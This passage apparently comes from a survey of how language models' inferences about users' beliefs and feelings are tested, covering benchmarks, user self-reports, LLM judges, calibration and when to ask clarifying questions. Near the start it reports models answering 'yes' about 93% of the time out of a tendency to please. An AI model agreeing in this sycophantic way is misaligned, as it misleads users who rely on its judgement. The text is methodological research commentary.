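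The last row provides very little evidence about whether models can judge a conversational move. The models answered "yes" about 93% of the time, whatever the suggestion, which Li and colleagues attribute to a tendency to please. The models' error rates imply that the correct answer was "no" in roughly 68% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten every model.

### Noticing what the user has got wrong

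In all of these tests, a question directs the model to somebody's mental state. The spreadsheet user asks no such question, so the assistant has to notice unprompted that the user is looking at the wrong file, and then do something about it.

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SynchToM. In one scenario, a user wants to make Chinese hot pot and is trying to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as one would a stock cube. The paste won't dissolve, so the user turns up the heat and stirs harder. InternLM, a small open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste mix. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce, not the broth.

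The benchmark has 390 such cases, drawn from software engineering, education, personal preferences and cultural differences. A language model used existing data to write most of each case, including the user's false belief and ten steps the user takes because of it. The model under test receives the request, what the user can observe, and none, five or all ten of the steps. It must explain what the user has misunderstood, describe the user's background and habits, and solve the problem.

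The 11 models ranged from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to open models with as few as 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the four subjects, GPT-5's score for solutions rose from 47 out of 100 when it saw none of the user's steps to 73 when it saw all ten. Its score for explaining the user's belief rose only from 60 to 69. Seeing what the user tried evidently helps a model find the right answer more than understand the mistake, so a good solution doesn't prove that the model inferred the user's belief correctly.

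Ruan and colleagues also gave three of the models the user's true belief and background, which improved the models' solutions. Giving them another user's belief and background made the solutions worse. They conclude that an accurate account of the user's mind causes better solutions. The experiment does show that models can use such an account, but a sentence stating what the cook has misunderstood reveals much of the answer, and facts about the wrong person would mislead anybody. It remains unclear how much a model's own inferences about the user shape its solutions when it isn't given this information.

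The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 6,522 similar cases, none about culture. The reward weighted the solution at 0.4, the belief and the description of the user at 0.25 each, and the format at 0.1. These are the scores before and after training, with all ten steps visible.

| Subject | Solution | User's belief | Description of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 65.6 to 68.0 | 44.3 to 45.8 | 32.9 to 30.8 |
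| Culture | 41.9 to 48.0 | 54.9 to 54.3 | 28.3 to 21.8 |
| Software engineering | 48.1 to 50.5 | 51.7 to 57.8 | 39.4 to 39.8 |
| Education | 54.0 to 56.7 | 48.3 to 52.3 | 31.2 to 29.0 |

Solutions improved by 2.4 to 6.2 points, most in the subject missing from the training data, which suggests that the model learned something general. But the gains depend on the model seeing what the user did. When it saw none of the user's steps, the score for solutions to the cultural cases fell from 23.8 to 13.6. The training and test cases also came from the same process, so the benefit for real users could be smaller.

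A program can't mark a free-form solution, so Qwen3-32B judged the answers against a checklist written for each case. GPT-5.2 gave the same mark as Qwen3-32B to 72% of the explanations of beliefs but only 50% of the solutions, though their marks were usually within a point of each other. An improvement of two or three points therefore depends on marks that another judge might not have given.

### What a correct answer is evidence of

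Hu and colleagues think tests should check whether a model matches people's computation, not just their answers. Nobody can list every situation in which people use theory of mind, so a set of correct answers always leaves most cases untested. They also point out that a system can easily pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. Some animals touch their own forehead when they see a red mark on it in a mirror, which psychologists take as a sign that they recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it senses a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognised itself, or that the test was useless for animals. The UserHarness rules passed ToMi in a similar way, scoring 100% without a language model.

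To learn how a model reaches its answers, researchers usually alter a familiar problem and check whether the model still gets it right. In one well-known story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and believes the label. When researchers made the bag transparent, several models still answered that Sam believed the label. They seem to have followed the familiar story without accounting for what Sam could see.

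A model can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to how well it infers beliefs. For example, it may not connect "transparent" with being able to see the popcorn through the plastic bag. People also do worse on these altered stories, though not as badly as models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the extra demands separately, and measuring people's performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

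Muchovej and colleagues take a third position, requiring only that a model have a coherent account of its own, even if it doesn't reason as people do or agree with them. This is probably the most useful of the three positions for a developer, since a model that contradicts itself when the subject changes from fruit to films will be hard to trust with spreadsheets. But consistency isn't enough, because a model could consistently and wrongly assume that every dissatisfied user has the wrong file open.

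### Leaked questions, shortcuts and clues

Published test questions end up in training data, so a model may already have been trained on the questions it is tested on. Hu and colleagues warn that developers of closed models can also train them on the examples they failed. The models then improve on those examples without reasoning any better. Testing open models with fixed weights prevents this retraining, but their original training data may also include older tests.

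New stories are a better control. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates them at random. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story, the best-known version of the false-belief test, but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. The random stories might be harder to follow, so in longer stories the researchers paired each belief question with a plain question that had the same answer but didn't mention beliefs. For example, they paired "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" with a question about where Alice went when all three were last together. In stories of 100 events, every model did much better on the plain question, so difficulty in following the events could not account for all the errors. GPT-5.4 was only nine points better than GPT-4 on the belief question.

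DialToM has a less convincing control for leaks. Yadav and colleagues replaced each description of a speaker with a contradictory one, so that the right answer became "none of the above". Gemini 3 Pro chose it 80% to 95% of the time, and they take this to rule out memorisation. But Mistral 24B, which had picked the true continuation only about 6% of the time, chose "none of the above" at least 97% of the time. A model that rejects every continuation can pass this control without understanding the speaker.

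Shortcuts in the wording can raise scores even on new stories. Zhong and colleagues reached 75% on ExploreToM mainly with two rules, naming the only room in the story or the container it mentioned last. Running such rules on a test first shows how high a model can score without tracking anyone's beliefs. Test writers can also remove the shortcuts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) puts the clauses in random order, so repeating the last colour mentioned doesn't work, and includes two colours in the harder questions. A small model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour, which it only had to copy, and 28% when the text mentioned two.

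Trott and colleagues found a less obvious cue, the verb in the last sentence. Both people and models were more likely to choose the object's old location when that sentence said what the character "thinks" than when it said where the character "looks", possibly because "thinks" often suggests that somebody is mistaken. This tendency would raise scores on a test made up only of false beliefs. It can be detected here because in half of the passages the character saw the object being moved and has a true belief.

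The answer options can also give a model clues. Zhong and colleagues found that in one group of two-option questions, every option containing "does not provide" was wrong. Researchers can check whether options help by asking the same questions without them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) did this with 900 questions, first as open questions and then with seven options each. The options helped some models but not others. When questions had many layers of belief, models seemed to rely more on eliminating options to reach the correct answer. Open questions remove these clues, and a program can still mark them when the answer is a room or a colour, but somebody has to judge whether an answer like GPT-5's advice about the sesame paste is right.

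## Comparing inferences with users' own reports

In a false-belief story, the author decides what Liam believes, but researchers who want to check an inference about a real user have to ask that user. The answer is a self-report, the person's own statement of what they were thinking or feeling.

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have compared guesses about people's thoughts with those people's own reports, using a method developed by William Ickes and colleagues. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links...* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers film someone in conversation, then play the recording back and pause it so that the person can report what was going through their mind. Other people watch the same recording and guess at the same points, and independent coders rate how well the guesses match the reports. Hodges and colleagues think the standard for judging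 guesses more or less has to come from the person being filmed, because only that person had the thought.

### Notes that the model never saw

In May 2026, *ThoughtTrace* applied a similar idea to conversations with AI. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University, MIT and Google Research recruited 1,058 people online and assigned each person one of 20 models without saying which. Participants chose two everyday tasks of their own, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes for each. Using buttons under the messages, they could note why they had sent each message and how they reacted to each reply, but the model never saw these notes.

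The result was 2,155 conversations containing 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes. At least 40% of the messages have no note, and users may not have skipped messages at random. About three quarters of the notes are 4 to 20 tokens long. Unlike the states that Gemini wrote for training simulators, the notes were written by users themselves, so they can show where a model's account of a user is wrong.

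GPT-5.4 first scored how much of each note the user had said openly, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (the message fully expresses the note). It compared reasons with the message they explained, and reactions with the user's next message. Three leading models then tried to infer each note in one sentence, and another model scored how closely each guess matched the note in meaning, again from 1 to 5.

| | Reasons | Reactions |
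|---|---|---|
| How much the user's message revealed | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.4's inferences | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's inferences | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's inferences | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average of the three models | 2.93 | 2.54 |

On this scale, a 3 means the guess captured part of the note but not its core, and a 2 means the guess was only vaguely connected to the note. Because the scale starts at 1, the average for reasons is slightly below the midpoint, and the average for reactions is lower.

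In the first row, users' messages scored higher against their reasons than the models' inferences did, so a system that repeated the message might have done about as well. This is only a suspicion and needs testing, because the two scoring guides differ slightly. For reactions, the models' inferences did capture something beyond the user's next message, which the models could usually see.

One of their failures came from relying too much on that message. A user on the way to the gym asked for a quick meal, got a detailed plan that included microwaveable rice, and replied that they didn't have a microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user liked the idea but was partly dissatisfied because it didn't suit their kitchen. In their note, the user praised the answer as very detailed and organised and made no complaint. The judge gave the inference 1 out of 5.

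*ThoughtTrace*'s slides conclude that inference is no substitute for asking. That may be right, but the study did not have people attempt the same task, so its scores don't show that models are worse at it than people. People do badly at similar tasks. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), 326 American students guessed what men from the Middle East were thinking during filmed interviews, and they averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Men did poorly even with their own partners in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, earning about 20% of the available points for inferring their partners' thoughts. These scales are too different from the one in *ThoughtTrace* for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that the precise content of a thought is hard for anyone to guess.

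### What the notes are good for

Models predicted a user's next message better when they could read the user's notes on their own thoughts. The three models' predictions scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity of meaning to the real message when the models saw only the conversation, and 30.6 when they also saw the notes. Claude gained most, going from 21.3 to 35.5. The researchers used only notes that an LLM judge had rated as informative, so the average note would probably help less.

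The notes would have revealed the answer if they had included the reason for the message the model was predicting. In the three examples printed in *ThoughtTrace*, the notes omit that reason. The model sees the reasons for earlier messages and the reaction to the latest reply. The description of the method is consistent with this, but is not explicit about whether the researchers left out the reason for the predicted message.

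A smaller leak is still possible because participants could write notes at any time, even after their ten minutes were up, so they may have written some reactions after sending their next message. One anxious user wrote in a note, "It always ask me questions", and also asked the assistant why it always asked questions instead of giving solutions. If the user wrote the note after that message, the models already had almost the same complaint to work from. Each note has a timestamp and the data are public, so anyone could repeat the test using only notes written before the message.

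Accurate notes can also mislead a model, because people don't voice every thought they have. Someone learning the piano noted that the answers had too many bullet points, but then wrote only that they wanted to focus on jazz and classical music. Gemini read the note and predicted that they would ask for ordinary paragraphs. All three models did worse on this message with the notes than without them.

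The researchers also used the notes to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies that had disappointed users to address the complaints in their notes. They then trained the model on each pair of replies to make the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. For comparison, they did the same with complaints that GPT-5.4 could detect in users' next messages in the same conversations, and with messages from WildChat. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding instructions, with GPT-4o judging how often each model's answers won.

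| Source of the complaints | Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 24.6% |
| WildChat users' messages | 1,000 | 41.8% |
| *ThoughtTrace* users' messages | 450 | 44.0% |
| *ThoughtTrace* users' notes | 1,000 | 47.9% |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the notes, since training on messages alone achieved 19.4 of the 23.3 points. A much stronger model wrote all the better answers, so the small model may largely have learned to imitate it. The notes also supplied more than twice as many training pairs as the messages did. A run with 450 pairs from each source would show whether the last 3.9 points come from better information about users or just from more data. The WildChat result suggests that the number of pairs isn't all that matters, because 1,000 pairs did worse there than 450 did here. Arena-Hard also tests how well a model follows instructions,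 which could improve without the model inferring users' states any better.

The researchers found 1,000 usable complaints in the notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations, which suggests that users kept more than half of their dissatisfaction to themselves. The true share could be smaller, because the tutorial asked people to say where and why they were dissatisfied, which may have prompted complaints they wouldn't otherwise have had. Still, an assistant that treats the absence of a complaint as approval will probably miss a lot of dissatisfaction.

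### When somebody else can see the scene

Users can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. The spreadsheet user with the old copy open would write "the correction failed" because they believe it did. To learn that this belief is false, and why the user holds it, a researcher also needs to know which file the user had open.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, built a standard of this kind from recordings of pairs of people searching a building. The searcher walked through it wearing a head-mounted camera, while the director gave instructions over an audio link from a map with mistakes in it. For six dialogues with 1,142 utterances, annotators who could watch the video recorded what each person believed, intended and had committed to after every utterance. Three models and a pair of human annotators did the same from the transcript alone. An LLM judge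 then listed where their records differed from the standard.

The table adds up the discrepancies over the six dialogues.

| Type of discrepancy | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 8.5B | People with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher and director hold opposing beliefs | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| A state in the standard is missing | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| A state has no support in the standard | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
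| A belief is wrong in some other way | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |

The clearest pattern is that the models added more unsupported states than people did. For example, a model might record that the searcher intended to follow the director's instructions where the standard contained no new goal. Such a goal may be true but too obvious for the annotators to write down. In *The Personalization Mirage*, models similarly made unsupported claims about invented people.

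The totals are much less reliable, because the judge made many mistakes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked its findings by hand for the first dialogue. When the models judged their own records, 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini listed were real, compared with 79% for Gemma and 73% for Claude. When Claude judged the human annotators, only 52% were real. Before the check, people had 187 discrepancies in that dialogue, slightly more than o3-mini's 177 and Gemma's 186. Counting only the real ones, people had 98, o3-mini 155 and Gemma 147. The correction moves people from third-fewest discrepancies to fewest, but it doesn't account for any that the judges missed.

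The standard also has limits. Some differences arise because the video shows something that neither person mentioned, so nobody could have inferred it from the transcript. Opposing beliefs aren't always an annotator's error, because a searcher and a director with a faulty map will sometimes really disagree. The video also shows which room the searcher is in, but not which room the searcher thinks it is. Nobody asked the searcher, so the annotators still had to infer this.

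### How far to trust a self-report

A long tradition in psychology, going back to an influential paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, holds that people are largely unaware of why they choose as they do and make up plausible explanations afterwards. If so, a model could correctly infer a user's real reason and be marked wrong because the user reported a different one.

Recent evidence is more encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features. Participants then rated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many participants had relied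 on a single feature, which made the task easy, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without them. Earlier studies typically found somewhat lower correlations, between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*.

*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people can report their reasons accurately without looking inward, by working them out from their own behaviour as an onlooker would. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other people all of a participant's choices and paying them for accurate guesses. These observers did worse than the participants, who therefore probably had some information that their choices didn't reveal. For judging an assistant, it matters little how the user arrived at an accurate report.

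But choosing a home from a list of features is unusually deliberate. People may know less about why they typed "never mind". Nobody has checked the notes in *ThoughtTrace* against behaviour in this way, and *ThoughtTrace* says they capture only what people could consciously put into words.

They also warn that writing notes can change the conversation. People who know they will have to explain a message may form a clearer purpose or a stronger opinion than they otherwise would. Participants learned in the tutorial that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes, which must have increased this effect.

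The most common problem may be that users' reports are true but incomplete. In another of the printed failures, a student getting help with a crowded timetable wrote that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude inferred that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. In their note, the student wrote that a solution felt close and that they had remembered another big problem, which they shared to get a more personal answer. Claude's inference scored 1 out of 5, yet the student presumably wanted advice about the interruptions as well. The student explained why they raised the problem at that moment, while Claude described what they hoped to get by raising it. A short note may give only one of these reasons, and a judge will find no match if the model inferred the other.

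### How far to trust the judge

*ThoughtTrace* told its judges to ignore wording and never let a model score its own inferences. Both precautions were sensible, but the second meant that GPT-5.4's inferences went to different judges from those that scored Gemini's and Claude's, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 may partly reflect more lenient scoring. The researchers say that the judges agreed with human readers on three printed examples of message prediction, but they don't report the overall rate of agreement.

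One of those examples counts as a success for the notes even though neither prediction resembles what the user said. For the anxious user who complained about all the questions, Claude predicted "I can't think of anything" without the notes and "I haven't really found anything that works" with them. The judge rated the second slightly closer to the complaint.

Telling an LLM judge to ignore wording may not be enough, either. In Hodges and Kezer's study, students whose guesses stayed closer to what a man was saying aloud got higher scores from human coders, even when his words were a poor guide to his thoughts. The higher scores may reflect useful information in his words, but an LLM judge could give credit just for repeated phrases. A developer can test for this by having the judge score two altered inferences. One keeps the meaning of the user's report but changes all the words, and the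 other keeps the words but reverses the meaning, for example by swapping "old copy" and "new copy". If the judge scores the second one higher, it is giving credit for matching words rather than matching meaning.

### A sounder way to run the comparison

A developer can avoid many of these problems by asking the user one short question after they send a message and before they see the reply, then locking the answer. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes the same safeguard in studies of couples, where researchers collect each person's report separately and keep it from the partner who is guessing. Asking after a random sample of messages limits the interruption and prevents users from choosing which thoughts to report. Comparing these users with a group who are never asked would show whether the question changes how people write.

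The developer should also record what the user could see, then score each claim separately. The spreadsheet user might report, "The total hasn't changed and I have a meeting in five minutes", while the software shows that the old copy is open.

| The model's claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The user thinks the correction failed | The report | Right |
| The user has the old copy open | The software | Right |
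| The user has plenty of time | The report | Wrong |
| The user is angry with the assistant | None | Undecided |

A single similarity score would hide the difference between these claims. It would probably also count the last one as a mistake, although the user may be angry and not have mentioned it. The developer can ask the user about undecided claims afterwards, but people readily accept plausible descriptions of themselves, as Forer's students did. Including some claims that the model made about other users would show how readily this user agrees.

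At least two people should mark a sample of the claims independently before discussing any disagreements, and the developer should compare the LLM judge's marks with each person's. Hodges and Kezer used at least three coders for every guess. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's annotators reached 100% agreement, but only after settling their differences, so the figure doesn't show how hard the judgements were.

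Simple percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. In *ThoughtTrace*, 72% of the reactions were plain approval. If a judge and a person each marked 72% of reactions as approval without reading them, they would still agree about 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 60% agreement were expected by chance, an observed agreement of 80% would give a kappa of (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

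The same 72% is a serious problem for any claim that a model can read users' reactions. A program that always guessed "the user is happy with the reply" would be right 72% of the time about whether a user simply approved. A model that was right 78% of the time would make only about a fifth fewer errors. *ThoughtTrace* reports no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 2.54 for reactions a stock sentence of approval would have scored. A similar problem arose with Hodges and Kezer's students. Those whose guesses drew more on stereotypes about Middle Eastern men were more accurate, though they had not necessarily learned anything about the particular man they were watching.

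However, a program that always guesses approval never finds the dissatisfied users, whom an assistant most needs to find. The developer should therefore also report what share of dissatisfied users the model identified, and how often it inferred a complaint the user didn't have, as GPT-5.4 did about the microwave. A model can track changes in users' satisfaction quite well and still rate everyone as less satisfied than they are, in which case an assistant built on it would keep apologising to people who liked its answers.

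## Stating confidence and deciding when to ask

An assistant that keeps apologising to satisfied users is treating its guesses about their feelings as facts. It would do less harm if it estimated its confidence in each inference and asked the user whenever that confidence was too low. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that inferences given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

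### The model's doubt and the user's doubt

The user may be unsure too. Suppose the spreadsheet user writes, "I think the total is still wrong." A model could be 95% confident that this user is only 60% sure the total is wrong. The 95% is the model's confidence in its inference, and the 60% is part of what it inferred. The assistant can help an unsure user by showing them how to check the total, but it may need to ask a question if it is unsure what the user believes.

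A user's wording is weak evidence of how certain they are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, so a user who says "I think" may have no doubt.

Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tested whether language models can forecast how certain speakers are. They used video calls between strangers, negotiations over camping supplies, and conversations with a booking service, along with ratings of how much the strangers liked each other and how satisfied the negotiators and customers were. Sicilia and Alikhani converted each rating into a probability, which they treated as the speaker's certainty of liking the other person, or of being satisfied, more than would occur by chance. The models had to predict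 this probability from the conversation.

At first the predictions were much worse than predicting the average for everyone. After the researchers rescaled them using 100 examples, the predictions explained 1.1% to 3.7% of the variation, depending on the model. People did little better on the calls between strangers, where their guesses explained 2.7% of the variation and the best model's explained 2.3%. The conversion may be part of the problem, because someone who rates a stranger four out of seven may be quite sure they like the person moderately.

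Sicilia and Alikhani also define "false uncertainty", the difference between how certain a person is and how certain they ought to be. Suppose a user is 95% sure that a correction has failed, but corrections in that situation fail only 20% of the time. The false uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and an assistant that could infer this would have good reason to offer an explanation. No model's forecasts of false uncertainty beat a constant guess, even after rescaling.

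### Claims that can be right or wrong

Calibration has no meaning for an open-ended description. If a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to "The user has the wrong file open, feels misled and is about to give up", the description may be partly right, and then nobody can say whether 0.8 was suitable. Splitting the description into separate claims, as in the comparison with users' reports, solves this problem if the model gives each claim its own confidence.

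The claims also have to be the same for every model in a comparison. Otherwise a model could improve its calibration by making safe claims, such as "the user would like a correct spreadsheet", with 0.99 confidence.

### Two measures and a worked case

To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group claims by stated confidence. In each group, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that were right, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

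calibration error = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score averages (confidence − outcome)² over all the claims, without grouping them. The outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model makes ten inferences at a confidence of 0.9 and ten at 0.6, and six of each ten are right.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Gap | Average squared error |
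|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (ten claims) | 0.6 | 0.3 | (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33 |
| 0.6 (ten claims) | 0.6 | 0 | (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24 |
| All twenty | 0.6 | 0.15 (calibration error) | 0.285 (Brier score) |

A formula in Sicilia and Alikhani's paper shows how much of the Brier score comes from overconfidence. The expected score is the variance of the outcomes plus the average squared gap between the stated and true probabilities. If each claim really has a 60% chance of being right, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which no choice of stated probabilities can remove. The rest of the 0.285 is the average squared gap, (0.3² + 0²) / 2 = 0.045.

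A model that gave every claim a confidence of 0.6 would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, so it would do better on both measures. But its confidence would be useless for telling a sound inference from a wild guess. Another model might give 0.9 to ten claims and get nine right, then give 0.3 to ten more and get three right. It would also be right 12 times out of 20 with a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would be better, at 0.15, because it gave higher confidence to the claims that were more likely to be right. Calibration error doesn't measure this.

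Even a model that improves in both accuracy and calibration may not have learned more about individuals. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) had two small models judge whether people had major depression. When the prompt began with a preamble mentioning brain imaging, the models became more accurate and better calibrated. But they gave depression a higher probability for both healthy and depressed participants, so at least part of the change was a general shift.

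Twenty claims are also too few to measure calibration error reliably. With ten claims in each group, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.10 by chance.

### Getting a confidence from a model

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a number. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) asks a model that grades students' work for its judgement and reasons, and then for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the judgement is correct. This order ensures that the model settles on an answer before rating it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase stands for a fixed range of probabilities, which avoids the ambiguity of words like "possible".

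The confidence that models state can be far too high. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models, and the models in *CogBattery* (2026) were on average less accurate than people but more confident. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that when one model captured a piece with high stated confidence in a game with hidden information, its belief about the piece was right in only 1 of 62 cases. Four other configurations were overconfident in the same way, but less so. A game differs from a conversation, but an assistant also has to infer something hidden, such as a user's intent, and then act on it.

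Another method is to run the same prompt several times and average the answers, or count how many agree. Sicilia and Alikhani averaged ten forecasts from each of four smaller models, and the share of variation the forecasts explained rose from about 0.7% to 1.9% on average. This takes ten times the computation. It also measures consistency more than accuracy, because a model that always fails to account for what the user hasn't seen can give the same wrong answer ten times.

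When the answers are lettered options, software can calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) tested this on ten small open models with 2,998 questions from opinion surveys. The entropy of these probabilities correlated at 0.5 or higher with how much people disagreed about the answer. Yet the models chose the most popular answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. On exam questions with known answers, the models tended to be wrong more often when the entropy was high.

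This kind of uncertainty may provide little information about one user, because a question that divides the public can have an obvious answer for someone who has just stated a view. Most commercial models also don't expose token probabilities.

After the second spreadsheet message, the posterior probability of a real error was 0.65. An advantage of using this posterior is that a developer can see how it was calculated, but it is only as good as the likelihoods and the list of explanations used to calculate it.

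Whatever the method, a developer can compare the model's numbers with users' reports and rescale them. Sicilia and Alikhani fitted a straight line from predicted to actual certainty, which cut the average error from 45 percentage points to 22. Rescaling corrects numbers that are too high or too low overall, but it can't add information. In the worked case, it would change the model's output from always 0.9 to always 0.6.

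### The same confidence on nine benchmarks

A correction that works for one kind of question may fail for another. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Jev, a "typed decision model" from TypeSafe AI. Jev receives a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a choice with a probability for each option instead of writing text. On 11,117 questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks, it averaged 73.2%, slightly ahead of the much older GPT-3.5, the best of the seven ordinary language models in the comparison. GPT-3.5 was ahead when the researchers left out the benchmarks' control questions.

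Chung and colleagues then looked only at answers to which Jev gave a probability of 0.90 or more. If the probabilities were calibrated, at most about 10% of these answers should have been wrong. Overall, 13% were wrong, but the error rate varied widely.

| Benchmark | Share of answers at 0.90 or above | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 47% | 1.8% |
| BigToM | 81% | 4.5% |
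| FANToM | 51% | 7.3% |
| ToMBench | 54% | 9.8% |
| OpenToM | 62% | 29.0% |
| SimpleToM | 47% | 34.9% |

Jev was highly confident equally often on ToMATO and SimpleToM, but those answers were wrong about 19 times as often on SimpleToM. Keeping only the most confident half or so of its answers cut the error rate from 40% to 23% on OpenToM, but only from 41% to 35% on SimpleToM.

The type of question may explain this. Two thirds of the SimpleToM questions ask what someone will do, or whether what they did was reasonable, given something they don't know. Jev got 44% of these right, compared with 89% of the questions about what the person knew. On another 200 SimpleToM questions about behaviour, adding the related question about what the person was aware of, without an answer, raised Jev's accuracy from 65% to 80.5%. Adding Jev's own answer as well raised it to 88.5%, but so did adding "No" every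 time. "No" was always the right answer to the awareness questions, so the gain doesn't show that Jev had worked out what each person knew.

Jev's choices also depended on the arguments attached to the options. Chung and colleagues reran 249 questions that Jev had answered correctly. It got 96.4% right with no reasons attached and 99.0% when each option came with its own plausible reason. When the researchers swapped the reason for the right answer with the reason for a wrong one, accuracy fell to 25.3%. With neutral filler text, accuracy was 96.8%, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

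Attaching a reason to each option could also correct mistakes. On 1,554 questions that Jev had previously got wrong, it raised accuracy from 10% to 71%. This exaggerates the benefit, because the sample included only questions Jev had failed, and the model that wrote the reasons had the right answers. On 2,958 other questions, accuracy rose by only 3.7 percentage points.

The experiments on reasons measured accuracy rather than confidence, but they matter for any system that argues for each explanation of a user's behavior before rating it. The rating may depend on how persuasive the argument is as well as on what the user did. An easy way to check is to swap the reasons between explanations and see whether the ratings change.

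### Calibrating evidence is a different task

In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" differently, to mean adjusting how much each piece of evidence counts toward an explanation. Their system, PIP-ToM, uses evidence only if the person concerned had access to it, it comes from a suitable source, and it bears on the question. For example, hearing that a magazine is in the cabinet is evidence of what the speaker said, but it doesn't establish where the magazine is. PIP-ToM multiplies a language model's score by more than 1 if the evidence supports an explanation, by less than 1 if the evidence contradicts the explanation, and by 1 if it does neither.

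Keeping separate records of what each character has seen makes a large difference. In 50 stories, an object was moved either in front of a character or out of the character's sight. When the character missed the move, PIP-ToM with GPT-4o answered 99% of questions about the character's belief correctly. Without the separate records, it answered 22% correctly, and every error gave the object's real location.

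However, Liao and colleagues note that the final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. When they weakened or strengthened all the multipliers, by raising them to the power of 0.75 or 1.25, average accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. The scores can change more. If two explanations start out equal and the evidence multiplies one of them by 3, that explanation gets a probability of 0.75, compared with about 0.70 under the weaker setting and 0.80 under the stronger. The choice is the same in all three cases, so accuracy can't show which probability is right.

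### When a question is worth asking

To turn a confidence into a decision, a developer has to assign penalties to wrong guesses and to questions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and 0.1 for a question. If the assistant's confidence is c, acting on its best guess has an expected penalty of 1 − c. A question that settles the matter has a lower penalty when 1 − c is more than 0.1, so the assistant should ask when its confidence is below 0.9. At 0.65, the spreadsheet assistant should ask, because guessing has an expected penalty of 0.35.

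The assistant should ask a question when its confidence is below a threshold, which is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking and 10 for a mistake, for instance because the user is about to send the sheet to a client, the assistant should ask at any confidence below 0.99. If the penalty for a mistake is only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the assistant should act without asking if its confidence is higher than that.

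Most questions settle only part of the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore compare the expected result of acting after each possible answer with the expected result of acting now:

value of a question = Σ p(answer) × (best expected result after that answer) − (best expected result now)

The assistant asks a question only if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. In the spreadsheet example, the probabilities after the second message were 0.16 for the old copy, 0.65 for a real error and 0.19 for a lack of time. Suppose the user has the old copy open only if the first explanation is true, and the assistant asks which file is open. An answer of "the old copy" identifies the problem, and after an answer of "the new copy" the best guess is still a real error. Asking therefore raises the probability of being right from 0.65 to 0.16 + 0.65 = 0.81. This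 gain of 0.16 is the value of the question, and it exceeds the penalty of 0.1.

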